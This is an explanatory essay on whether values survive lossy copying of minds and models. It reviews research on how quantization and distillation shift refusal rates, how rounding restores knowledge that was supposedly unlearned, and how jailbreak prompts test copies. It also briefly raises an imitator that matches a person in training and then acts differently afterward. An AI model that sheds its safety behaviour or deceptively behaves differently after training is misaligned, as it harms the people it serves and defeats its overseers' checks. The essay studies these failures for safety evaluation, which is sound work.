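# Do values survive lossy copying of a mind or model?

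## What lossy copying is, and what it would mean for values to survive

A lossy copy of a mind or model keeps some of the original and drops or distorts the rest, so nobody can rebuild the original exactly from the copy. Such copies are already in everyday use. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 chat models, released in 2025, takes up 54 gigabytes, more than most home computers can hold in memory, so Google also published a version with the model's numbers rounded. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Willison, 2025) gives that version's size as 14.1 gigabytes. People who run Gemma 3 at home mostly run rounded copies like this. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, shows 37.5 million downloads on its Gemma 3 page, and an example in its documentation lists the model in a 4-bit format called Q4_K_M.

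Google writes on the information card for one rounded copy, *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf*, that it preserves "similar quality" to the 16-bit original. The benchmark scores on the card are for the pre-trained models, and the safety section describes tests of Gemma 3 models in general, with no separate results for the rounded file. Anyone who downloads that file is trusting that Google's findings about the original also hold for the copy.

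Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of six small models (not Gemma) and a range of rounding formats to check how far such trust is justified. The study scored each combination on the quality of its writing and on how often it refused harmful requests. In nine of them, quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The 68-point fall was in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, rounded by a method called GPTQ, even though its main quality score rose by 8 points. Yet in Q4_K_M, the format in Ollama's example, every model's refusal rate moved by less than 3 points when another model graded the answers, although one of the six Q4_K_M copies failed Kadadekar's wider checks. GPTQ and Q4_K_M both store a weight in roughly four bits, so the amount of information a copy has lost does not determine whether it has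 kept its values, if "values" means what an agent reliably favours and refuses when it chooses.

### What a copy keeps

A zip file is a lossless copy because it preserves every byte of the original. A photograph on a phone is usually lossy. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, compares a JPEG image of about 3 megabytes with the 25 megabytes of the same picture written out point by point. JPEG encoding discards fine shifts of colour that the eye barely notices, and MP3 encoding discards sounds that people wouldn't hear. Information theorists call the size of the copy its rate and the error in it its distortion, and ask how few bits will keep the distortion under a chosen limit. The answer depends on how one measures distortion, and engineers choose a measure to suit a particular receiver. In Conklin's example, an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the only information in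 the signal.

Lossy copying could change a model's values without the usual checks showing it. Engineers who round a model's weights commonly check that it still predicts text well. For instance, Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models* reports that its method cut by 54% the increase in perplexity that rounding causes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a sample of text. If the sample contains few harmful requests, the score can miss a large change in how the model answers them.

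Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, puts the point in symbols for models that learn by imitation, and the same symbols fit any copy. Let T be the original, S the copy and m the score that the engineers report. Their claim of success is that m(S) ≈ m(T). For some other trait c, the loss is

Δ_c(T, S) = the average, over situations x drawn from D_c, of d(φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x)).

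Here D_c is the range of situations in which the trait matters, φ_c is what we can observe of the trait, and d is the distance between two observations. A close match in m does not bound Δ_c. If the trait is refusal, D_c consists of harmful requests. If it is a person's honesty, D_c would have to include temptations, which may never arise during an ordinary week of observation.

Copying can lose information in different ways. Quantization rounds each weight of a network to one of a small set of numbers. Pruning sets weights to zero or deletes whole units or layers. In distillation, engineers train a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, so the student can inherit only what those outputs convey. An emulation would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, built from a scan and detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has yet made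 one of a human being. Brain injury is not a form of copying, but a stroke, a tumour or dementia leaves an altered version of a person, whose conduct relatives and doctors can compare with what they remember. That comparison is the nearest thing to evidence about what a faulty emulation would be like.

Losses also accumulate. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the Gemma 3 models as products of distillation. To make the rounded versions, Google then ran about 5,000 further steps of training that simulated low precision, with the unrounded model's probabilities as the target. The rounded model that runs on a laptop has therefore been through two rounds of imitation and one of rounding.

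### Weights, and the two stages of training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model cuts a passage into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes on the results. The final output is a probability for every token that might come next. To write a sentence, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and runs the calculation again. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. The same weights produce the model's grammar, its knowledge of geography and its tendency to decline dangerous requests, so there is no separate file of values that an engineer could copy with special care.

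Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm adjusts every weight to make the token that actually follows more probable. Google reports using 14 trillion tokens of text for the 27-billion-weight model. Conklin regards the result as itself a lossy copy, since tens of terabytes of writing shrink to gigabytes of weights, which retain what helps prediction. After pretraining alone, a model will continue almost any text, including a recipe for poison. The second stage, post-training, teaches it to behave well. People, or programs that stand in for them, mark some answers as better than others, and further training makes the better ones more likely. Most of a chat model's refusals come from this stage. In Conklin's terms, post-training changes the measure of distortion from how well the model predicts text to how well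 its responses please people.

Pretraining and post-training probably contribute different things to a model's morals. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite earlier findings that models pick up most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, while post-training shapes how they organise and use it. They also tested models on MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. When models wrote their own checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, those of three leading models captured 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points, and those of four small models, with between 3 and 8 billion weights, captured 81 to 86%. When the models instead wrote free analyses, the leading ones covered 68 to 72% of the points and the small ones 54 to 58%.

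So a small network can hold a good deal of moral knowledge but has more trouble applying it unprompted. The small models were not copies of the large ones, however, so the experiment cannot show what compressing a model would do to its moral knowledge or its use of that knowledge. The models also lost some points because of flaws in the benchmark. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were worded more narrowly than the benchmark's own rules allow, and rewriting them raised the average score of 13 models from 71 to 89.

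### Moral knowledge, motive and restraint

A cashier alone with an open till has to know that taking the money would be theft. She also has to want not to steal, or at least care about the people who would bear the loss. If her rent is due and she starts to reach for the money, something has to stop her. If the shop's owner found money missing that evening, he could not tell from the count which of these had failed.

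Values in this sense consist of moral knowledge, the motive to act on it, and the restraint that stops other impulses. Zhu and Lazar similarly ask that a capable AI system understand and respond to moral reasons and also constrain its behaviour accordingly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the ability to make sound moral judgements from a stronger competence that also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and finds the stronger kind missing in current language models. Weaker definitions are enough for comparing a copy with its original. A model's motive is whatever it steers towards when its instructions leave the matter open, and its restraint is whatever stops it from continuing a text when it easily could. Neither definition requires deciding whether the model cares. The three-part division is a way of sorting evidence, and a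 brain or a network need not contain three matching parts.

Knowledge is the easiest of the three to test, because a questionnaire is enough, and the easiest to mistake for the other two. Haas and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for morally relevant reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses their term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model can reproduce the surface of moral reasoning with no stable commitment underneath. Joshua May, a philosopher and one of the paper's co-authors, told UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." Models' training text includes the standard test cases and commentary on them, so a copy could pass a famous dilemma from memory after losing much else. A copy could also seem to have changed its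 mind when only the question format had changed. In one case that the paper cites, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a short free reply.

### What the tests measure

Most tests of compressed models measure refusal, bias or moral judgement. Kadadekar's set is typical: harmful requests that a model should decline, attempts to talk it out of declining, questions that invite a popular falsehood, and questions that invite a stereotype. Each test consists of one prompt and one answer. These tests measure values only indirectly, and their results do not always agree even for an uncompressed model, as some of the full-precision baselines in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) show.

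| Model, before rounding | Multiple-choice safety questions, % correct | Harmful requests in English, % safe | In Korean, % safe | In Arabic, % safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 66.6 | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5 | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.4 | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |

Gemma did worst on the written questions and best at handling harmful requests in English. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but they do show that a score for moral knowledge cannot replace a test of conduct. Llama gave safe answers to 83% of the harmful requests in English and 15% of those in Korean. Some of that gap may come from poor Korean rather than willingness to help. Still, the original Llama may never have had a settled aversion to doing harm, in which case a copy that kept its English rate exactly would have preserved something narrower.

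### Where the question arises

Compressed models in ordinary use are the most immediate case of lossy copying, and compression is getting more aggressive. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* announces copies for phones that use only two bits per weight in some parts of the network. The text-only version of the smallest model needs less than a gigabyte of memory. The announcement covers memory, speed and quality but does not mention refusal. Wang complains that companies likewise deploy distilled student models as substitutes for their teachers based on a headline score.

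The question also arises in plans for aligning future AI, that is, for making it pursue what people want. Some of these plans pass values from one system to the next by imitation. In iterated distillation and amplification, for example, each new model learns to imitate a slower, more careful arrangement of its predecessors. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an online essay, treats imitation as a gradual form of copying a person. Suppose someone scans a woman's brain and runs the emulation faster than the brain itself. The emulation would be more capable than she is, but the writer expects it would still want much of what she wants and wish her well. If so, a stronger agent can in principle be aligned with a weaker one. Without a scanner, a program could learn about her gradually from her behaviour and recordings of her brain, acting at each point on its best guess at her interests.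 The program would be a lossy copy until this process ended. The writer wants it to recognise itself as "a partial upload that wants to be completed", and to leave her alive and able to complete it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues against the idea that a good imitator must resemble the person it imitates inside. Predicting the woman is harder than behaving like her, because a predictor has to assign probabilities to all the actions open to her, while an imitator need only produce one she might plausibly take. Training by imitation rewards prediction, so it may produce a system cleverer than she is that works her out from the outside, as an actress works out a part. Such a system would match her during training but might act differently afterward. The essay accepts this reasoning and proposes making prediction easier by giving the learner data from her brain,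 at first fresh and later increasingly out of date. No experiment yet supports this remedy.

Some proposals would upload trustworthy people so that their emulations could do work too risky to hand to an AI. These proposals rely on the scan instead of the gradual learning. The hopeful argument about the woman and her emulation depends on a good scan, and it would not apply if the scan kept her cleverness but lost her patience or her sympathy. The writer concedes that even a good copy would tend to drift away from her after the split unless it kept studying her.

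### Keeping the values and keeping the person

Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would be the person who was scanned or somebody new with the same memories. Values could survive in either case, since two different people can want nearly the same things. Conversely, a man whose character changes after a brain injury may keep nearly all his memories, and his family and the law still treat him as the same man, but he no longer cares about what he used to. The question of identity hardly comes up with chat models such as Gemma, which has millions of downloaded copies, but anyone can test whether a particular copy still declines to help with a poisoning.

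The two questions do overlap for values that refer to their owner, which *Alignment as uploading with more steps* calls indexical. Its writer wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, not merely to have somebody solve them. If that wish is copied word for word into an emulation, it becomes a wish about the emulation, and fulfilling it may do little for the original. If it is rewritten to still concern the original, it is no longer a wish to do mathematics oneself. We have to decide whom the "I" in such a value refers to before we can say whether it has survived. The wish that children should not go hungry doesn't raise this difficulty, because it doesn't refer to its owner.

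## How to tell changed values from noise or lost ability

Suppose a chat model refuses to explain how to poison a neighbour's dog, but a copy with rounded weights explains it. The copy may be less averse to doing harm, or it may have lost the ability to recognise an indirectly worded request as harmful. Or the original may have been so close to helping that almost any disturbance would have changed its answer. Only the first is a change of values, but researchers can't tell from a single changed answer which of the three happened, so they have to compare many answers.

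### Shift and churn

Suppose researchers give the original model and its copy the same 1,000 harmful requests, and 100 of the answers differ. The churn, or share of answers that differ, is 10%. If 50 refusals turned into help and 50 answers went the other way, the shift, or net change in the refusal rate, is zero. If 80 refusals turned into help and 20 answers went the other way, the churn is still 10%, but the refusal rate has fallen by 6 percentage points. If each changed answer were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 80 to 20 would occur about once in a billion trials, while one at least as uneven as 55 to 45 would occur more than a third of the time.

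Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that six ways of compressing language models by rounding changed their accuracy on seven standard tests by no more than about 2 points, yet flipped up to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong. Flips in the two directions nearly cancelled out, even though the models had more right answers to lose and more ways to go wrong, because their wrong answers changed more easily. In one 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the originally right answers to a broad knowledge exam changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

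Refusals can behave in the same way. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports a test of 320 harmful requests on Mixtral 8x7B, with the model's stored notes on the text so far (its KV cache) rounded to 3 bits. The refusal rate only fell from 37.5% to 35.9%, but a third of the original refusals turned into compliance. The model therefore lost about 40 refusals and, given the totals, gained about 35.

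A copy's values can change even when the shift is zero. If the 50 new refusals in the example were all about picking locks and the 50 new compliances were all about poison, the copy would have different priorities but the same refusal rate. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found this kind of cancellation in tests of social bias, where opposite changes in how models stereotyped different groups left the overall score steady. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found that up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased with no change in the total. They attribute the flips largely to the models' uncertainty, which would make many of them noise. Sorting the prompts by subject before counting is an easy way to check for changed priorities.

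### Weakly held decisions go first

A model can choose between two answers by giving each a score. The gap between the scores is the margin, m, and copying adds an error to it. If these errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s, a decision flips when the error points against it and is larger than m. The probability of that is

P(flip) = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. Take a spread of 2. A refusal with a margin of 1 flips with probability Φ(−0.5), or 31%, and a refusal with a margin of 6 flips with probability Φ(−3), or 0.13%. If coarser rounding doubles the spread to 4, the figures become 40% and 6.7%. The weak refusal was not much better than a coin toss to begin with, but the firm one is now about fifty times as likely to fail. Small errors therefore mostly disturb decisions that the original barely made, and firm commitments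 fail in numbers only once the error is comparable to their margins.

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested the formula on reward models, which score other models' answers during training and so help determine what values those models acquire. Each reward model judged which answer was better in 2,985 pairs. In one 4-bit copy, 119 choices flipped, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points. Across 30 combinations of model and rounding method, 89% to 100% of the flipped choices had margins smaller than 2s. Small models had the largest share of choices within that range. In one family, the share was a quarter for the smallest model and 7% for a model 13 times the size.

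The formula predicted somewhat too many flips in all 30 combinations. It predicted far too few for one chat model that Shewale and colleagues used as a judge, where 37.6% of decisions flipped against a predicted 23.6%. Some judges' decisions flipped at margins of three to five times s, where a bell curve would predict almost no flips, so a wide margin protects well against flips but not completely.

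Its assumption that errors point both ways equally often has better support, at least for next-token choices. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. When a choice was fragile, errors from rounding, pruning or deleting layers each pushed it toward the boundary about half the time. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, cites a different account, in which quantization shrinks all margins roughly in proportion. Shrinking a margin doesn't flip a decision by itself, but it makes any other error more likely to do so, because halving m has the same effect on the formula as doubling s.

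Random errors can change how often a model refuses requests, even if they are equally likely to flip a refusal or an acceptance. If a model refuses 900 of 1,000 requests and noise flips a tenth of each kind of decision, 90 refusals disappear and 10 appear, so the refusal rate falls by 8 points. Shewale and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they gave reward models wrong but persuasive solutions to mathematics problems. In four small models, one rounding method produced 146 harmful flips, from right to wrong, and 54 helpful ones, from wrong to right. The original models had mostly been right, so they had more right decisions to lose, and a larger share of their wrong decisions flipped. A lopsided count therefore does not by itself show that a copy has come to prefer wrong answers. It is a reason to check the margins and the rate of flipping in each direction.

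### Baselines and controls for ability

The basic precaution is to give the original and the copy the same prompts in the same format, so that differences between prompts aren't mistaken for differences between models. Another is to test a nearly lossless copy as well and measure how much its answers change. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, did both with three small chat models. For each of 562 harmful requests, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue, which left many replies near the boundary between helping and refusing. In the table, a positive shift means that the copy gave more harmful replies than the original.

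| Model | 8-bit copy, churn | 8-bit copy, shift | 4-bit copy, churn | 4-bit copy, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.6% | +0.7 points | 18.0% | +6.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.1% | −1.2 points | 18.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.0% | −1.2 points | 8.0% | −1.6 points |

The 8-bit copies predicted ordinary text almost as well as the originals, yet up to a tenth of their replies changed category. A 10% rate of such changes in a 4-bit copy would therefore be weak evidence of changed values or lost ability. The 4-bit Llama's replies changed category on nearly a fifth of the requests with no net shift. Only the 6-point shift in Qwen2.5 is too large to put down to chance, and Kaya's further experiments with artificial errors of the same size link it to the particular pattern of the rounding.

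The baseline needs checking too. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that restarting the same 4-bit copy flipped up to 20 decisions in one model and 22 in another. Rounding itself had flipped 139 and 136, so the paper puts the noise at roughly a seventh of the effect. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, found that with one popular 8-bit method, the answers depend on which other prompts the computer processes in the same batch. Rearranging the batches changed 57 to 119% as many answers as rounding did. A researcher using that method as a baseline would have to keep the batches fixed.

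Ability has to be measured separately from values. Kaya measured how well each copy predicted the original's replies to 200 harmless prompts. The 4-bit Llama had lost the least of the three models by that measure, yet it complied with jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's refusals) 10.3 points less often than the original. General damage is a poor explanation for that drop. So is better recognition of harm, because the copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the same style. The copy seems to have become more sensitive to the style itself.

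In Kadadekar's audit, two copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost writing quality and refusals together. Nobody can tell from those scores whether the copies' values changed or whether they could no longer understand the requests. A more direct control would be to ask each copy whether each request is harmful. If a copy correctly labels a request as harmful and still helps with it, lost moral knowledge doesn't explain the missing refusal.

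### Reading a model's values

Refusal tests are the easiest way to test a model's values. A program sends harmful requests, and a keyword list, another model or a person labels the replies. Labelling errors can look like a change in values. Abbas and colleagues compared a typical keyword list with the judgements of two people and found that it caught only a third of the refusals, in a sample that deliberately included some known failures. One family of models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe that the list did not contain. Other models began with a long preamble and refused after the program had stopped reading. Labelling error can create a false difference between original and copy if rounding changes how the model phrases its refusals, but error that is the same for both can only shrink a real difference. With a repaired list, refusals across eight small models fell by an average of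 4.7 points at 4 bits. After correction against the human labels, harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 points.

Moral-choice questions cover more than refusal. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) described pairs of people by one act each and asked ten leading models which person was morally better. From about 1,700 choices per model, they rated each of 229 acts using the Elo method, which ranks chess players from their wins and losses. They then described people by two acts each. The sum of the two ratings explained 73% of the variation in how the models ranked these people, but every model ranked a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above a person with two minor virtues whose ratings had about the same total. A copy could keep the original's ranking of single acts and still judge people with several acts differently. The nearest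 thing to a direct test is *UniComp* (2026), discussed in a later section, which compares answers to moral-choice questions before and after compression.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went further and computed a single preference order over 500 possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed 23 models two events at a time, made them answer "A" or "B", and swapped the order of the options to cancel any liking for one letter. The method treats the worth of each event to the model as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and fits these numbers so that

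P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

This has the same form as the margin model, with the difference in worth as the margin and the combined uncertainty as the spread. If the fitted numbers predict choices left out of the fit, the preferences form a consistent order. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. The orders stayed much the same across seven languages, misspelt prompts and different labels for the options. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and predicted 94% of the left-out choices on average. Its main subject is a gap between such preferences and the models' behaviour.

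A model can express consistent values in one question format and different values in another. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o ranked human lives by nationality when it had to choose, but valued them equally when a neutral answer was available. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found only a weak correlation between the values implied by models' short decisions on everyday dilemmas and the order in which the same models presented arguments in long answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a possible reason. If it is right, a researcher who fits one preference ordering to a model is averaging several.

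Comparing a copy with its original in a single format removes only some of this trouble. Abbas and colleagues tested SmolLM2 1.7B on 2,000 questions, each with one true and one false answer. Rounding to 4 bits appeared to raise accuracy by 9.8 points when they scored the probability of each answer's full text, but to lower it by 13.6 points when they asked for a letter. Rounding had changed which answer position the model favoured, and when they averaged over both answer orders, the fall in the letter format was 7.3 points. Other forced choices between "A" and "B" are open to the same error.

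Very few studies, if any, compute a full preference order for both a model and its compressed copy. Research on compression therefore provides little evidence about whether a copy still ranks outcomes as the original did.

### Measuring character after a brain injury

Doctors have the same problem and fewer remedies, because they cannot question the patient as he was before the injury. They have to get the baseline from memory or old records, and usually ask a relative to rate how honest, patient or considerate he was then and is now. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols relied on relatives in their survey of families living with dementia. A wife's rating draws on years of conduct that no clinic could observe. But she may remember her husband as kinder than he was, and if she is exhausted she may mistake forgetfulness for indifference, since either could make him miss a birthday.

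Dilemma tests give every patient the same case, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Researchers can compare the patients' answers with those of healthy people, or with those of patients with damage elsewhere in the brain to account for the general effects of injury. Tests of memory and intelligence control for ability. Dilemmas are limited because the case is imaginary and the answer has no real consequences. An unusual choice may also come from misreading the story.

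Records of arrests, dismissals and debts come closest to measuring the values people act on, but they are sparse and depend on opportunity. A man whose daughter keeps his bank card cannot gamble away his savings, so his clean record may reflect her care rather than his values. If he is first arrested for shoplifting at seventy, he may have stopped caring about theft, or he may have forgotten to pay.

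These measures often disagree, largely because an examiner in a clinic does part of what the patient must do alone at home. The examiner points out the moral question, sets out the options, removes distractions and waits for an answer. At home the patient has to notice the question himself, perhaps while angry or tempted, and hold back an impulse within a second or two. He may correctly explain to the examiner why one should not insult a guest, then insult one at dinner that evening. The opposite can also happen. Someone who answers on a written test that she would push the man off the footbridge may never face a choice like it, and may go on treating the people around her kindly.

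## Rounding a model's weights

Developers usually publish a language model's weights as 16-bit numbers. To make a 4-bit copy, a program splits the weights into groups, often of 32 or 64, and rounds each weight to the nearest of sixteen evenly spaced values set for its group. A chat model learns most of its refusals late in training, and late training can change a weight by much less than the gap between two neighboring values.

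### The arithmetic of rounding

The gap between neighbouring values is the step size, written Δ. In the simplest scheme, with N bits per weight,

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1) and Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ),

where max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group and Q(w) is the value that replaces w. Suppose the largest weight in a group is −0.16. At 4 bits, Δ is 0.16/8, or 0.02, so the group can use the values −0.16, −0.14 and so on up to 0.14. A weight of 0.105 lies 5.25 steps from zero, which rounds to 5 steps, or 0.10. The file stores the 5 in four bits, and stores Δ once for the whole group. With overheads of this kind, the 4-bit format that Kaya used most takes up 4.5 bits per weight.

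Rounding moves a weight by at most Δ/2, or 0.01 in this group, although a weight above the highest allowed value can move slightly further. If the errors spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, they average zero, and their variance is

(1/Δ) × ∫ e² de (from −Δ/2 to Δ/2) = Δ²/12.

The typical error is the square root of the variance, about 0.29Δ, or 0.006 here. Removing one bit doubles Δ and quadruples the variance. At 8 bits the same group would have steps of 0.00125, a sixteenth as large. In a typical weight matrix from the two models Kaya measured, the combined 4-bit errors were about 9% of the size of the weights.

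More elaborate methods choose the rounded values to limit changes in the model's output. As GPTQ rounds weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the rounding errors. AWQ rescales the weights before rounding so that the most influential ones lose less precision. Both estimate influence from a sample of ordinary text, often from sources such as Wikipedia, which contains few requests for help with a crime. They therefore give no special protection to weights that matter only when the model has to refuse.

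Suppose late training raises a weight in the example group from 0.105 to 0.108. Both numbers round to 0.10, so the 4-bit copy loses the change. If training instead raises a weight from 0.109 to 0.111, the rounded values are 0.10 and 0.12, so the change grows tenfold, from 0.002 to 0.02. An 8-bit copy would turn both changes into 0.0025, close to their true sizes of 0.003 and 0.002.

If the weights are evenly spread, a change d smaller than the rounding step Δ crosses a rounding boundary with probability d/Δ. If Δ is 0.02 and training raises many weights by 0.002, about a tenth of them rise by 0.02 in the rounded copy and the rest stay the same. The average change is still 0.002, but it is concentrated in the few weights that were near a boundary. Rounding might preserve, erase or exaggerate a behaviour added by such small changes, and we cannot tell which from the arithmetic alone.

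### Unlearning that rounding undoes

Experiments on unlearning test the idea most directly. Unlearning is extra training that makes a finished model forget something, such as a copyrighted book or a person's address. Engineers keep the changes small to protect the model's other abilities. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, is usually 0.00001 or less in unlearning, compared with 0.0001 or more in ordinary training of large models.

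Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, trained one model on the Harry Potter novels and another on BBC news articles, then tried to make them forget the texts. They report that when they used four unlearning methods with safeguards for the models' other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

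The published scores roughly confirm this. Averaging the four methods over both sets of texts and both tests of recall gives 23% and 86%. The second figure compares each rounded model with a rounded copy of the original model, which had unlearned nothing. Rounding also lowers the original model's recall somewhat, so comparing the rounded models with its full-precision version instead gives 62%.

Even complete forgetting would not bring these percentages to zero, because a model can guess part of a text it has never seen. One of the recall tests scores, out of 100, how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real one. A rounded model trained only on fan-wiki pages about Harry Potter scored 13.6. The model trained on the novels scored 13.0 after unlearning by one method, but its 4-bit copy scored 75.6. With two other methods, the 4-bit copies scored 66.0 and 70.9. Only the fourth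 method's copy, at 17.9, scored close to the wiki-trained model.

Rounding also reversed the side effects of unlearning. The first method had cut the model's score on questions about the wiki pages from 66.9 to 33.7, but the 4-bit copy scored 51.3, close to the 50.5 of a rounded copy of the model from before unlearning. Rounding to 8 bits hardly changed the model's recall. GPTQ and AWQ did no better than plain rounding in tests on the news articles. These results fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation that most weights round to the same values before and after unlearning, so the 4-bit copy is nearly the same as a 4-bit copy of the earlier model. Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that a weight must change by more than Δ for its rounded value to change, since a tenth of Δ can be enough near a rounding boundary. It is less clear why the weights that do round to new values don't preserve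 the forgetting.

If small changes are the problem, larger ones should help. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and restricted the updates to the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge. With one method, this reduced the 4-bit copy's recall of the novels from 70.9 to 16.1, but with another, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35% to almost zero. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead proposes searching for weights that can move some distance in any direction without bringing the knowledge back. It reports that less of the knowledge returned under both GPTQ and AWQ.

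After 4-bit rounding, some chat models comply with more harmful requests, but others refuse more than before. If rounding undid safety training as it undoes unlearning, all of them would drift back toward their pretrained state and comply more.

### Errors of the same size with different effects

Kaya tested the three small chat models described earlier in two settings. In one, Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply, and in the other, the model began its own reply to a jailbreak prompt. No 8-bit copy shifted significantly in either setting after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

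Rounding Qwen2.5 3B to 4 bits raised its rate of harmful replies by 6 percentage points when Kaya wrote the start of each reply, according to an automatic judge. Kaya also labelled a sample of the replies by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one, and estimated a rise of 19.4 points, with a range of uncertainty from 6 to 33. The rate did not change significantly when Qwen2.5 began its own replies to jailbreak prompts.

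Llama 3.2 3B showed the reverse pattern. It shifted only when it began its own replies, and it became less compliant. Kaya first noticed the drop in compliance on 200 jailbreak prompts, predicted that it would recur, and confirmed it on 400 new ones. The copy refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak than the original did, but it refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often. When Kaya started the replies to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", the shift disappeared. The third model, Qwen3 4B, did not shift significantly in either setting.

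The same kind of rounding made one model more compliant and another less. Each model might tend to shift in its own direction under any large enough disturbance, or the direction might depend on which weights the rounding raised and which it lowered. To decide between these explanations, Kaya calculated the rounding error E, the difference between each rounded weight and its original W, and built 16-bit models with altered versions of that error.

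The mirrored version subtracts E from the weights instead of adding it. The shuffled versions keep the same errors but reassign them among the weights within each group. The Gaussian versions replace E with random numbers from a bell curve, scaled to keep the total disturbance the same. The last two versions add half of E and twice E. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

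| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, reply started for it | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

If the models had leans of their own, the shuffled and Gaussian errors would have pushed each of them the same way as the real error did. Instead they pushed both ways, with averages of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and −1.1 for Llama. A simple approximation accounts for most of the table:

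shift ≈ g₁E₁ + g₂E₂ + g₃E₃ + …,

where E₁ is the error in the first weight and g₁ is how much raising that weight increases compliance. Reversing every error reverses the sum, and doubling every error doubles it. Shuffling breaks the pairing between errors and weights, so the terms mostly cancel. The mirrored results are the weakest part of the evidence, since neither differs clearly from zero, though both differ clearly from the result for the real error.

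The size of an error still limits how far it can shift a model. Some of the random errors moved Llama by 6 or 7 points. Kaya made only six random errors for each model, and focused on these two cases because they had already shown a shift. The real errors may therefore be the same kind of disturbance as the random ones, with effects at the high end of the same range. The controls do show that the size of an error does not predict the direction of the shift.

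A perplexity check would probably not reveal the half-size error, which raised Llama's average prediction loss on ordinary replies by only 0.005 nats (a unit of information) per token. Yet Llama complied with 5.8 points fewer jailbreak prompts. Kaya also looked for a warning sign in the direction of internal activity associated with refusal. The rounding errors moved both models along this direction as expected, but so did errors that left behaviour unchanged.

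Earlier work on random changes to weights, which Kaya cites, partly supports this account. Peng and colleagues found that such changes leave a model's average safety intact up to a certain size. Razan and Shivam found that random noise predicted fewer changed decisions than real 4-bit errors caused, although the refusals that broke were those with the narrowest margins, as one would expect.

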